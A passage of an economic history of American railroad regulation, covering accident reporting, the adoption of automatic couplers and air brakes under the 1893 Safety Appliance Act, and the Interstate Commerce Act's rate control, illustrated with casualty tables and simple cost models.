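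British figures had a similar gap. The 1840 Act covered any accident that caused personal injury, but Esbester finds that some companies sent in no returns and others seem to have thought they needed to report only injuries to passengers. Parliament tried to include workers in the count in 1871. The number of reported injuries jumped again when officials tightened the definition of an accident in 1895 and 1906.

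In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission at first relied on railroads' annual reports for information about accidents. Congress required interstate railroads to report accidents to the commission in 1901, but the law was vague and gave the commission little authority. The much stronger Accident Reports Act of 1910 required companies to report, under oath, every collision, derailment or other accident that hurt someone or damaged equipment or track, and to state its cause. It also let the commission investigate serious accidents itself and summon witnesses. Railroads disliked having to report, but they preferred one national system to a different one in each state.

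Reported injuries to workers then rose sharply:

| Year | Workers killed | Workers reported injured | Injuries for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 4,534 | 87,644 | 19 |
| 1909 | 2,610 | 75,006 | 29 |
| 1911 | 3,602 | 126,039 | 35 |
| 1913 | 3,715 | 171,417 | 46 |

Better reporting probably explains much of the rise in injuries, which made the work look twice as dangerous in six years even though fewer men were dying. Companies could leave a crushed finger out of a report more easily than a death, and the Federal Railroad Administration believes they recorded minor injuries poorly before 1910. However, the ratio of injuries to deaths was already climbing by 1909, so the 1910 reporting law cannot be the only cause. The liability law of 1908 may have given injured men more reason to report their accidents.

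Even with good accident statistics, a rule could take decades. The figures soon showed that collisions were a major cause of death, and in 1903 the commission called for a law requiring block signals. In 1907 it recommended them again but told Congress that it lacked operating data, although British railways had used them for decades. A board of experts studied signals for five years and in 1912 also supported them. In 1922 the commission ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train controls, but Congress did not give it general power to require block signals until 1937, 48 years after the British Act.

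## Automatic couplers, air brakes and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes on freight trains 44 years before it gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) general power to require block signals. Both devices worked on long freight trains by the end of 1887, and few managers denied that they were better than the old equipment. But freight cars ran all over the country behind other companies' engines, so a company gained little from new equipment until most other companies had bought it too.

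### How the Janney coupler worked

Eli Janney was a clerk in a Virginia dry-goods store with no training in engineering. *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (Invention & Technology, 2006) describes how he hooked the fingers of his hands together, saw that they would make a coupling, and whittled a model with his penknife. He patented the design in 1873.

A Janney coupler is shaped like a half-closed iron hand, with a hinged hook called the knuckle as its fingers. When two cars meet, the impact swings the knuckle shut around the one opposite, and a pin drops to lock it. To separate the cars, a worker lifts the pin with a rod that reaches the side of the car, so he doesn't have to stand between them.

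The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested the coupler in 1874 and put it on 152 passenger cars over the next four years, but kept the link-and-pin on its 5,000 freight cars. In 1876 its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, also adopted the coupler for passenger cars and left the old couplers on 13,697 freight cars. It wanted a better coupling but did not want to pay Ezra Miller's licence fee of $100 a car.

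Besides their financial concerns, freight managers worried that an engine might not be able to start as many cars with Janney's coupler, which held the cars close together. Link-and-pin couplings were loose, so an engine starting a heavy train took up the slack and set the cars moving one at a time. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and railroad commissioner who became the leading campaigner for the new equipment, rode on trains that tested this. Coffin's *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, written from memory in December 1902, reports that the engines hauled just as many cars with close couplings as with loose ones.

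### Why freight trains had to wait for air brakes

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. It sent compressed air from the locomotive straight to the brakes on each car, so a broken pipe left the train without power brakes. In his later automatic brake, a pump on the engine fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills a reservoir under each car. The brakes stay off while the pipe stays pressurized. When the engineer lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each car opens, and air from the car's reservoir presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If the train breaks in two, the pipe empties and the brakes come on automatically, as HowStuffWorks explains. The carriages that ran away at Armagh needed this kind of brake.

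By 1880 railroads had put the automatic brake on 2,211 American locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library. It worked well on passenger trains, which were short. On a long freight train, the drop in air pressure that applied the brakes took several seconds to reach the last car. If the rear of a train moving at 40 miles an hour begins braking five seconds after the front, the last car travels almost 300 feet in that time, and the cars at the back run into the ones ahead.

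In 1885 the associations of master car builders and master mechanics, who managed the railroads' cars and engines, set up a joint committee to find a brake for freight trains. It invited inventors to bring fifty-car trains to Burlington, Iowa, for trials. Coffin attended the trials, which lasted three weeks in the summer of 1886. Brakes that worked well on fifteen to thirty cars produced shocks on a fifty-car train that could demolish the rear cars and wreck their freight. The committee reported that no existing brake was safe for such a train.

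It repeated the trials in 1887 with much the same result, though Westinghouse's brake did best. Westinghouse went back to Pittsburgh, set up fifty brakes in one of his workshops and experimented for about three months. His improved valve let air out of the pipe at every car, so the drop in pressure travelled along the train much faster. That September, a fifty-car train going down a steep grade at 40 miles an hour stopped within 500 feet with hardly a jolt, and Coffin wept for joy.

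Railroads therefore had a good excuse for not having air brakes on long freight trains before late 1887, but the technical problem explains less of the delay after that. In *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, Usselman (1984) finds that the exchange of cars among many companies created obstacles that passenger trains did not face. A company that wanted freight brakes could not choose the technology on its own, as it was used to doing. Most railroads bought the brakes only after they had developed ways to make such decisions together.

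Some railroads installed air brakes before the 1893 Act required them. By 1891, 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. The company crossed mountains, where brakes were especially valuable, and its cars could travel very long distances without leaving its own line. The Northern Pacific had already gone bankrupt once, but it could still pay for brakes when they were useful enough.

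### Half the cars, a quarter of the couplings

Exchanging cars slowed the spread of automatic couplers because a coupling is automatic only if both cars have the new device. If a share s of all freight cars have compatible automatic couplers and cars meet at random, the probability that both cars have the new device is s². The probability that both have the old device is (1 − s)², and the probability of one of each is 2s(1 − s).

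| Share of cars with automatic couplers | Both automatic | One of each | Both link-and-pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A company that fits the new coupler to one more car gets an automatic coupling about one time in ten when a tenth of other cars have it, and about nine times in ten when nine-tenths do. The price is the same either way, so every company does better by letting others go first. These figures assume that cars meet at random, which they did not. A large railroad that kept many cars on its own lines could gain more from starting early, although even the Pennsylvania had to couple its cars to those of its neighbours.

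The transition could also be dangerous. To join an automatic coupler to a link-and-pin coupler, a brakeman still had to stand between the cars, and the two devices now had different shapes. When half the cars had been converted, half of all couplings would be of this kind. The federal government singled out these combinations as a cause of deaths and injuries when it argued before the Supreme Court in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904). Two automatic couplers might not fit each other either. In 1891 American railroads reported 47 different styles of coupler.

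Partial adoption was even less useful for brakes, because a single car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it. If a share b of cars have brakes and a crew puts a long train together at random, the engineer controls the brakes on an average of b/(1 − b) cars before the first car without them. That is one car when half the cars have brakes and nine when 90 percent do. A crew could avoid the problem by moving all the cars with brakes to the front, but that meant more switching in the yard, during which men got hurt coupling cars.

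### Voluntary standards and state laws

The Master Car Builders' Association, founded in 1867, was the obvious body to choose a standard coupler, but for years its members raised the matter and put it off. They had limited budgets and far too many designs to choose from, since inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887. That year, after testing some of the better designs, the association adopted the Janney type. In 1888 the coupler's manufacturer gave up part of its patent rights so that other firms could make compatible couplers.

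This removed two good reasons for delay, but the standard was only a recommendation. In 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. Invention & Technology concludes that everyone seemed to be waiting for everyone else, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, with little effect. By the middle of the decade, conflicts between state laws had led state governments and parts of the industry to ask for a federal law, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. Coffin drafted a law for Iowa, which the legislature passed in 1890 with seven votes against it in the lower house and none in the upper. Nebraska copied it. According to American Heritage, all railroads ignored Coffin's law. Iowa also could not make a company in Ohio refit the cars it sent west.

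### Coffin's campaign

When Coffin joined the Iowa commission in 1883, it investigated the deaths of passengers but not those of trainmen. An earlier annual report had expressed regret for trainmen's deaths and described them, in substance, as an inevitable condition of their work. Coffin began travelling on freight trains to see the work for himself. He found that coupling caused most of the accidents, but falls from trains caused more deaths.

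Coffin wrote to every religious and family newspaper he could find, and once posted more than 2,000 letters in a day. He also spoke at the car builders' conventions. At the Burlington trials he overheard the committee chairman explain why railroads were paying for such expensive tests. The chairman said that the public would soon demand a law because of men like Coffin, and the companies wanted to know what it would be safe to buy. If Coffin remembered this correctly, the prospect of regulation was already affecting the industry six years before the Act.

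There were no national casualty figures yet, so Coffin scaled up Iowa's, first by miles of track and then by the number of locomotives. In 1888 he presented the results at a conference of state commissioners in Washington, and many protested that he must be wrong. Kentucky's commissioners went home, asked their railroads for casualty reports, and reported that trainmen there suffered more casualties than Iowa's figures implied.

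President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a railroad safety law in his annual message of 1889. He called it a reproach that any class of American workers should face a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". He repeated the request each year, and by 1892 he could cite new ICC statistics showing that coupling had caused nearly 16 percent of railroad workers' deaths and over 36 percent of their injuries in the year to June 1891.

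Accounts differ on how much the unions did. Invention & Technology calls the railroad brotherhoods, as the main unions were known, "surprisingly passive". But Coffin records that their conventions passed strong resolutions for the law and that thousands of men signed petitions, and the Federal Railroad Administration also reports strong union support. The brotherhoods may have joined late, but their support let Coffin tell Congress that more than 100,000 men who ran trains wanted the bill.

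### What the companies argued

Many railroad presidents and managers came to the hearings. Most of them agreed that automatic couplers were desirable but opposed any law. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a Senate committee that his company was installing the equipment as fast as it could and would finish before the deadline in Coffin's bill. He said railroad men knew best what their workers needed. One senator was so impressed that he left without hearing the other side. About five years after the Act passed, the same railroad asked for five more years to comply, because it had equipped only about half its cars.

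The companies objected mainly to the cost. Opponents told Coffin that his proposals would require $25 million to $30 million, or about $25 to $30 a car. Coffin later put the true cost at $100 million or more. Savings on death payments would have justified spending only about $1 a car, far less than even the opponents' estimate. An opponent reportedly said that Black workers were cheaper than automatic couplers and power brakes. Coffin did not know who had said it, but the bill's supporters used the remark very effectively against the railroads.

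The industry was divided, however. Southern railroads fought the bill hardest, while the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged Coffin to keep going. Several leading northern railroads had already spent heavily on the new equipment but still had to accept other companies' unequipped cars, which kept their men in danger. A law that applied to everyone would make their investment worthwhile. Coffin publicised their complaint and thought this helped greatly.

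The bill nearly failed several times. In the final weeks of the Congress that ended in March 1893, the Senate committee voted against a version the House had altered. Coffin spent two days and nights rewriting it, and the Senate passed the new text on 11 February with ten votes against. In the House, opponents tried to block it through an all-night session by demanding roll calls and motions to adjourn. They also read telegrams from southern railroad workers who said they did not want the law. George Wise, the Virginia congressman in charge of the bill, called the telegrams frauds because they all seemed to come from the same author. On 27 February the House passed the bill by 181 votes to 85, just over the two-thirds needed under the rules for a quick vote.

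### What the law required

The U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* became law on 2 March 1893. It set these requirements for railroads in interstate commerce:

| From | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1895 | Secure handholds on the ends and sides of every car |
| 1 July 1895 | Couplers at a standard height on freight cars |
| 1 January 1898 | Couplers that lock on impact and that men can release without going between the cars |
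| 1 January 1898 | A power brake on the driving wheels of every locomotive |
| 1 January 1898 | Power brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control the train's speed without brakemen using hand brakes |

The height rule was necessary because two Janney-type knuckles can slip past each other if one car sits much lower than the next. Congress left the height to the American Railway Association, an industry body, which chose 34½ inches above the rails for empty cars on standard-gauge track and allowed the coupler to sink up to three inches under load.

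The law addressed the coordination problem by making each railroad responsible for every car on its line, including cars that belonged to other companies. It did not name the Janney coupler or any other design. The law also allowed a railroad that had fitted enough brakes to refuse cars whose brakes did not work with its own, even though common carriers normally had to accept traffic from connecting lines. A company that was slow to fit compatible brakes therefore risked having its cars turned away.

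Each violation carried a $100 penalty, and federal prosecutors had to sue when they received a sworn report of one. A single fine was about equal to the cost of equipping a car by Coffin's estimate, and several times that cost by his opponents' estimate. The Act also stopped companies from arguing that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

The Interstate Commerce Commission could give railroads more time if they showed good cause. In *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, decided nine days before the deadline, it gave the companies that had applied another two years and required them to report their progress every six months. By the middle of 1898, 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. In December 1899 the companies asked for a further year. Labour organisations attended the hearing to give their side, according to the newspaper report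 *Ask Still Further Time on Their Safety*. The commission granted seven months in *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*, which made the final deadline 1 August 1900.

The companies said they were short of money, and the depression of the 1890s had put many of them into receivership. But Coffin points out that the first railroad on the list of those asking for more time, the Chicago and Alton, had paid an 8 percent dividend every year from 1888 to 1898.

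### Fewer crushed hands

The official figures, reprinted by the Federal Railroad Administration, show a large fall in deaths and injuries from coupling and uncoupling cars:

| Year | Trainmen killed | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Trainmen injured | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 1.73 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 1.13 | 5,539 | 34.6 |
| 1896 | 157 | 0.96 | 6,457 | 39.6 |
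| 1898 | 182 | 1.07 | 5,290 | 31.0 |
| 1900 | 188 | 0.98 | 3,803 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 163 | 0.78 | 2,377 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 141 | 0.63 | 2,457 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 269 | 1.06 | 3,506 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 198 | 0.70 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

Economists, including Hersch and Netter (1990) in *The impact of early safety legislation*, have used the Act as a case study of early safety regulation. The death figures alone are weak evidence that the Act worked. The death rate fell by a third between 1893 and 1894, more than half of the whole decline to 1902, but the main deadline was still years away, and companies could not have refitted enough cars in twelve months to cause such a large drop.

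The depression that began in 1893 better explains that first drop. Railroads employed 11 percent fewer trainmen in 1894, and with less freight to move, those who remained probably coupled fewer cars. Companies may also have kept their more experienced men. Aldrich notes that newly hired workers were relatively likely to get hurt and that safety tended to worsen in booms.

Coffin wrongly credited the law with nearly all the improvement. He calculated that within four years of the Act, about a thousand fewer railroad workers were dying each year, but by his own account companies had then equipped slightly less than half their cars. If cars met at random, less than a quarter of couplings would have been automatic. Coupling deaths among trainmen fell by only 163 between 1893 and 1897, so most of the lives he counted must have been saved in some other way. Air brakes may have saved some of them,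 but the fall in traffic probably mattered more.

The injury figures are much better evidence that the new equipment worked. The injury rate fell from 28.3 per 1,000 trainmen in 1899 to 19.9 in 1900 and 11.4 in 1901. The commission's statistical years ended on 30 June, so the 1901 figures cover almost exactly the first year after the final deadline. Railroads were hiring rapidly at the time, so a depression cannot explain the fall.

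The fall also came late, as we would expect if a coupling is automatic only when both cars have the device. With 68 percent of cars equipped in 1898, about 46 percent of couplings would have been automatic. Equipping the last third of the cars would have made the other 54 percent or so automatic.

The injury rates allow a rough test of this. Suppose the 1901 rate of 11.4 injuries per 1,000 trainmen is the rate when every coupling is automatic, and that a quarter of cars had the new couplers in 1893. About 6 percent of couplings that year would then have been automatic, with the new couplers on both cars, and the rate with no automatic couplings would have been about 51. Weighting the two rates by the proportions for 1898 predicts a rate of 33, and the actual rate was 31. If the benefit had grown in line with the share of cars equipped, the prediction would have been 27. The match may be partly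 luck, because this calculation cannot explain the sudden drop in injuries in 1894 or their rise by 1896, when traffic was recovering and mixed couplings were becoming more common.

### Whether the law or the technology deserves the credit

Even if the couplers prevented most of the injuries, railroads might have bought them without the Act, since some were already doing so before it passed to raise productivity. Once enough cars had the new couplers, each remaining owner would have had more reason to switch.

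The Pennsylvania Railroad's record suggests that equipping the cars would have taken much longer without a law. The company was rich, believed in the equipment and had promised to finish ahead of the deadline, but after five years of legal pressure it had done only half the work. Smaller railroads that wanted to avoid the expense were unlikely to move faster. The Act probably did most to speed up work on the last third of the cars, where the largest gains were.

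Coupling also became safer for British trainmen, though Britain had no law requiring automatic couplers. In Aldrich's figures, coupling killed 0.83 of every thousand British trainmen in 1895 and 0.74 in 1901, a fall of 11 percent. The American rate fell by 35 percent over the same years, from 1.20 to 0.78. If American railroads had improved only as fast as British ones, their rate in 1901 would have been about 1.07, and around 60 more trainmen would have died that year. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the Act, but starting in 1895 excludes the sharp drop at the beginning of the depression.

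Coupling was also only one of the ways that trainmen died. Between 1889 and 1901, by Aldrich's figures, their death rate changed as follows:

| Cause | Deaths per 1,000 in 1889 | Deaths per 1,000 in 1901 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1.73 | 0.78 | −0.95 |
| Falls from cars and overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.03 | −1.22 |
| Everything else | 3.54 | 4.54 | +1.00 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 7.35 | −1.17 |

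The coupling rate given for 1889 is identical to the official one for 1893, so it may belong to the later year. On these figures, air brakes may have saved more lives than couplers, because fewer men had to climb along the roofs. But an increase in other deaths offset almost half of the combined gain. Busier lines are one likely reason. Better brakes also let railroads run longer and heavier trains, so companies may have given up some of the added safety to move more freight.

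Coupling deaths did not fall much further after 1902, and in some years they rose sharply. The Federal Railroad Administration cites a trade journal's suggestion that better reporting hid some of the improvement. This explanation is more convincing for injuries than for deaths. Workers also still had to step between cars to connect the air hoses by hand, because automatic couplers did not join them. According to Savage, coupling and uncoupling killed 70 of every 100,000 train crew in 1908 and 2.5 in 1996.

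### A brakeman at Promontory

On 5 August 1900, four days after the final deadline, the Southern Pacific told a brakeman named Johnson to couple an engine to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. The engine had a Janney coupler and the dining car had a Miller hook. Both were automatic, but they would not lock with each other. Johnson went between the engine and the car to couple them, and the bumpers crushed his hand so badly that it had to be amputated above the wrist.

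He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The majority held that a locomotive was not a "car" under the Act, that the empty dining car was not in interstate use while it waited for its next train, and that each vehicle had an automatic coupler anyway. Under this last holding, a railroad could comply with the Act and still send men between the cars to couple them.

Congress closed these gaps in 1903, before the case reached the Supreme Court. A second Safety Appliance Act applied the rules to locomotives and to all vehicles on railroads engaged in interstate commerce, whether or not the couplers were of the same make. It also replaced the requirement for a "sufficient number" of braked cars with a minimum of 50 percent of each train, and allowed the ICC to raise that minimum. The commission raised it to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. In 1904 the Supreme Court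 decided that the original Act had already required couplers to work with each other, and ordered a new trial for Johnson.

Companies also argued in their defence that they had taken reasonable care. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1908, in a case about George Taylor, a brakeman who had died between a car with an automatic coupler and one with a link-and-pin. The ban on link-and-pin couplers had not yet taken effect, so his family's claim rested on the height rule, since the two couplers may have differed in height by as much as four inches. The railroad replied that it employed competent inspectors and had given the crew metal wedges to raise a sagging coupler, and that if another worker had failed to use them, that was a fellow servant's negligence.

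The court held that the Act had replaced the ordinary duty of care with an absolute one, so a railroad was liable for an injury caused by a car that did not meet the standard, however careful it had been. Justice Moody wrote that someone had to bear the hardship of such an accident, and that Congress could reasonably place it on those with some control over the causes. Taylor's family still lost their verdict, because the trial judge had told the jury that a fully loaded car's coupler must be exactly 31½ inches high, when the law allowed any height from 31½ to 34½ inches. In a separate case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1911) held that reasonable care was no defence against the government's fines either.

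The rule gave railroads a reason to check equipment constantly, since a coupler that was legal when new could sag or break. It also meant that injured workers did not have to prove what a manager knew or should have known. Combined with the liability law Congress passed in 1908, it made a defective coupler much more expensive for the railroad.

A third Safety Appliance Act, in 1910, added ladders, steps, hand brakes and secure roof walkways to the required equipment. The ICC was to standardise their placement so that workers could find a handhold in the same place on every car, even in the dark. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Williams* (1917), the requirement for ladders, handholds and walkways dated from 1 July 1911. Aldrich judges that most of the equipment rules Congress passed after 1900 did some good, but that their combined effect was small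 because they dealt with fairly minor risks.

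## Railroad market power and the Interstate Commerce Commission

Shippers rightly complained that railroads charged the most where they had no competitor, and their complaints led Congress to create the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Both this pricing and the rate wars that helped to bankrupt many railroads arose because a large part of a railroad's costs stayed the same however much it carried.

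### Why railroads fought rate wars

A railroad owes interest on its bonds and has to look after its track even if its trains run nearly empty. If F is the fixed cost for a year, c is the extra cost of carrying one more ton, and q is the number of tons carried, then

average cost per ton = F/q + c

Suppose F is $1 million and c is $1:

| Tons carried in a year | Fixed cost per ton | Extra cost per ton | Average cost per ton |
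|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 500,000 | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| 250,000 | $4 | $1 | $5 |

If a railroad has $1 million in fixed costs and spends another $1 on each ton it carries, it makes money at any rate above $3 a ton when it carries all 500,000 tons on a route. If a rival with the same costs builds a second line and takes half the traffic, each company needs $5 a ton to break even. But each still gains from accepting any rate above $1, because it owes the $1 million whether or not it carries the freight.

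If one company cuts its rate to $4.50 and wins all the traffic, it makes $750,000 and the other loses $1 million, so the other will cut its rate too. If both end up charging $1.10, each loses $975,000 a year, which is slightly better than stopping its trains and losing $1 million.

Bankruptcy did not end the railroads' rate wars. A railroad in receivership could stop paying interest on its bonds, so it could afford to charge less than its solvent rivals.

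One company could serve this route for $1.5 million a year, while two would spend a total of $2.5 million. A single railroad was therefore the cheapest way to carry the freight, but it could charge whatever shippers would pay. In practice, fixed costs also rose with traffic, since a growing railroad eventually needed more engines and a second track. But in the short run, managers deciding whether to accept a low rate faced much the same choice as in this example.

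### Pools, rebates and short hauls

Railroads tried to stop the rate wars by forming pools, in which they agreed on a rate and divided the traffic or the revenue in fixed shares. If the two railroads in the example agree to charge $6 a ton, each carries 250,000 tons and makes $250,000. But either could secretly offer one of its rival's big customers a rate of $5. Winning 100,000 tons this way would add $400,000 to its profit, as long as it did not have to share the money.

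Sharing all the revenue removed much of the temptation to cut rates, but companies quarrelled over their shares, and American courts would not enforce the agreements. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes nearly all the main long-distance routes as having cartels that only partly worked, with rates that swung often and widely.

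Railroads usually gave secret discounts as rebates, returning part of the published rate after the shipper had paid it. Large shippers such as Standard Oil could demand rebates because they controlled so much traffic, while their smaller competitors paid the full rate.

Railroads recovered more of their fixed costs from places that only one line served. In 1886 the Supreme Court considered a typical case from Illinois. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria to New York, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

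A town like Gilman could be better off with such prices, absurd as they looked, than without the long-distance freight. Suppose a railroad with the costs above carries 400,000 tons of long-distance freight at $1.50 a ton, the most it can charge without losing the freight to competitors. That contributes $200,000 towards the fixed costs. The railroad must recover the other $800,000 from its 200,000 tons of local freight, so it has to charge local shippers $5 a ton. Without the long-distance freight, it would have to charge them $6.

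This defence has two weaknesses. A monopolist could keep the $200,000 instead of passing it on to local shippers. Local businesses also competed with businesses in the big cities, so they could lose customers to rivals that paid lower rates, even if their own rates were as low as the railroad could afford.

### State control and the Wabash decision

States had set transport prices long before the railroads. *Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor, 2024) describes how states that owned canals used tolls to protect local industry. In 1841 Ohio charged two to four times as much to carry salt from New York as to carry salt made in Ohio. Shipments of salt from outside Ohio through Cleveland fell from 109,000 barrels to 36,000 by 1847. Ohio also set tolls that favoured flour over unmilled grain, which helped its millers compete with those in Buffalo and Rochester.

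Maggor argues that railroad rate control continued this practice and was a form of industrial policy. Western states needed outside capital to build railroads but did not want to become mere suppliers of grain and minerals, so they used rates to encourage local manufacturing. This helps explain why states cared so much about differences in rates between towns, which would matter little if they only wanted to stop a monopolist from overcharging. The canal tolls are clear evidence of what states intended, but it is harder to know how much rate control contributed to the growth of western industry, since these states also had cheap food, coal and a fast-growing population.

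Illinois created a Board of Railroad and Warehouse Commissioners in 1871, and Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin soon followed. The new rate laws became known as Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' society, although merchants in towns with high rates also campaigned for them.

The railroads argued that a state took their property when it limited their prices. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago grain warehouses controlled by nine firms that agreed on their charges every year. The court held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it. It said that anyone who thought a legislature had set prices too low should appeal to the voters. The court upheld several railroad rate laws on the same day.

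Nine years later, the court took away much of this power. When Illinois tried to punish the Wabash railroad for overcharging shippers in Gilman, the court ruled that only Congress could regulate a journey that crossed state lines, even the part inside Illinois. States could still control rates for trips entirely within their borders, but no government now controlled rates for trade between the Midwest and the East.

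### The Act of 1887 in the courts

President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887. The Act required rates to be "reasonable and just", banned pools and discrimination between customers, and made railroads publish their rates and keep to them. Its fourth section prohibited railroads from charging more for a short haul than for a longer haul in the same direction on the same line that included it, but only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". A five-member commission would hear complaints, but it had to go to court to enforce its orders when a railroad ignored them.

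Three Supreme Court decisions in 1897 left the system in an odd state. In March the Court ruled 5–4 in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 applied to railroads, so they could no longer agree on rates even without a pool. In May it ruled that the commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but not set a new one. A railroad that lost a case could lower its rate by a few cents and make the shipper start again.

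In November the court ruled on rates to Troy, Alabama, which were higher than those to Montgomery, farther down the line. It held that competition at Montgomery could make the circumstances there different, so the higher rate to Troy could be legal. Railroads usually charged less for the longer trip because they faced competition at the far end, so the ruling removed most of the ban's force. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the court had gone far towards making the commission useless.

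The law now stopped separate railroads from fixing rates together, but did much less to stop them from merging. The bankers who reorganised bankrupt railroads after 1893 had already begun to combine them, partly to end rate wars. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's mileage. The government won one important case in 1904, when the Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a holding company that controlled the two main railroads across the northern plains. Elsewhere, railroads gained similar control by buying large blocks of one another's shares.

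Congress rebuilt the commission's powers in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 punished both railroads that gave rebates and shippers that took them. Many railroads supported it because rebates to the biggest shippers cost them a great deal. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint, and the commission's orders took effect unless a court stopped them. The act also let the commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, which made it harder for them to hide their earnings. In 1910 Congress removed the wording that had weakened the rule on short hauls and let the commission suspend rate increases while it investigated them.

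### Whom the Act served

The traditional view is that Congress passed the 1887 Act to protect shippers from monopolies. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation because their pools had failed and they needed the government to keep rates stable. Economists later developed a general theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it, and often used the ICC as their main example.

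Price changes after 1887 give some support to both views. Rates for short hauls fell, as the traditional view predicts, while rates on competitive long-distance routes rose somewhat and became steadier, as Kolko's view predicts. However, strong demand could also have caused the rise in long-distance rates, which weakens it as evidence for Kolko. The ban on pools is also hard to reconcile with his view, since railroads writing their own law would surely have made pools legal and enforceable.

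Gilligan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both price changes. Suppose that two railroads comply with the rule on short hauls by charging $3 a ton for every trip. If one cut its long-distance rate by 50 cents, it could win another 50,000 tons, which would bring in $75,000 after an extra cost of $1 a ton. But under the rule it would also have to cut the rate on its 200,000 tons of local freight, which would cost it $100,000, so it would lose money overall. The rule could therefore lower rates for isolated towns and discourage rate wars on the main routes. A companion article, *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), presents the Act as a bargain between the two chambers of Congress that gave something to both short-haul shippers and some railroads.

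Gilligan and colleagues tested this theory with an event study of monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. Around the Wabash decision, which made a federal law more likely, shares in coal companies, which the study used to represent short-haul shippers, rose 9.1 percent more than general market conditions would predict. Southern railroads gained 10 percent and those between Chicago and the East Coast gained 3.3 percent, although this last result could easily be chance. Railroads with higher returns on capital, which suggest more local monopolies, gained more, while the success of a region's cartel made little difference.

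This is evidence that investors did not expect the Act to ruin railroads, but it doesn't show who wanted it. The Wabash decision also freed railroads from state rate laws, which alone could have raised their share prices. The comparison of different kinds of railroad relies on only five regional groups. The results also changed between versions. The 1987 draft found further gains when the commission began work, but the published article, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), found that the commission's early rulings on short hauls reversed some of the railroads' gains. The article concluded that this was inconsistent with the idea that the short-haul rule was an important part of early regulation.

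*The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) examines how House members voted on railroad regulation. On 30 July 1886 the House voted 134 to 104 for a strict bill by John Reagan of Texas over a milder Senate bill. Members from the former Confederate states supported Reagan's bill 57 to 4, and almost all of New England's members opposed it. The debate was mostly about routes between Chicago and New York, perhaps because Southern members didn't need persuading.

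Poole and Rosenthal gave every member a position on a two-dimensional map based on all their votes. Members' positions on the main dimension closely matched how often they sided with southern Democrats on other subjects. Positions on the map correctly predicted 92 percent of the votes on Reagan's bill, while local economic measures, such as the value of farmland and the returns that railroads earned, predicted 81 percent. The House approved the final compromise by about five to one, and on that vote neither method did much better than guessing that everyone would vote yes.

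A member's general outlook may partly reflect economic interest, since a poor farming region might oppose railroads, eastern banks and the gold standard for the same reason. But the votes are evidence against the idea that the Act was mainly a deal between particular railroads and their customers. Railroad regulation had also become part of a wider regional conflict. In December 1884, the House voted repeatedly on whether the bill should ban racial discrimination on trains.

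Poole and Rosenthal also doubt that the Wabash decision caused the Act, because debates before the decision already showed that some bill would pass. The decision may still help explain why Congress dealt with rates before safety. It stopped states from regulating interstate rates, while they could still pass many safety laws for interstate trains. In 1888, for example, the Supreme Court let Alabama require licences for engineers on those trains. Congress's authority over safety was also less certain than its authority over rates, and Savage reports that legal challenges to it continued until 1915. The brakemen's lack of political influence was therefore probably not the only reason they had to wait for federal safety legislation.

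### How rate control affected maintenance

Low rates can make a railroad less safe if it responds by neglecting its track. Many historians and economists think this happened in the mid-twentieth century, but rate control did not have this effect at first. In 1911 the commission refused the large increases that eastern and western railroads had requested. Railroads still cut annual worker deaths by more than two-thirds between 1910 and 1930, while the commission controlled their rates. They had little competition for long-distance freight then, so most could earn enough to maintain their lines.

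Low rates were only part of the problem with regulation. When trucks on public highways later took much of the most profitable freight, the commission made it hard for railroads to adapt. It often refused to let them close lines that lost money, so they could save money on those lines only by spending less on repairs. It also blocked some rate cuts that would have helped them compete for traffic. In 1961 the Southern Railway tried to cut its grain rates by about 60 percent after buying larger cars, and spent four years fighting for permission.

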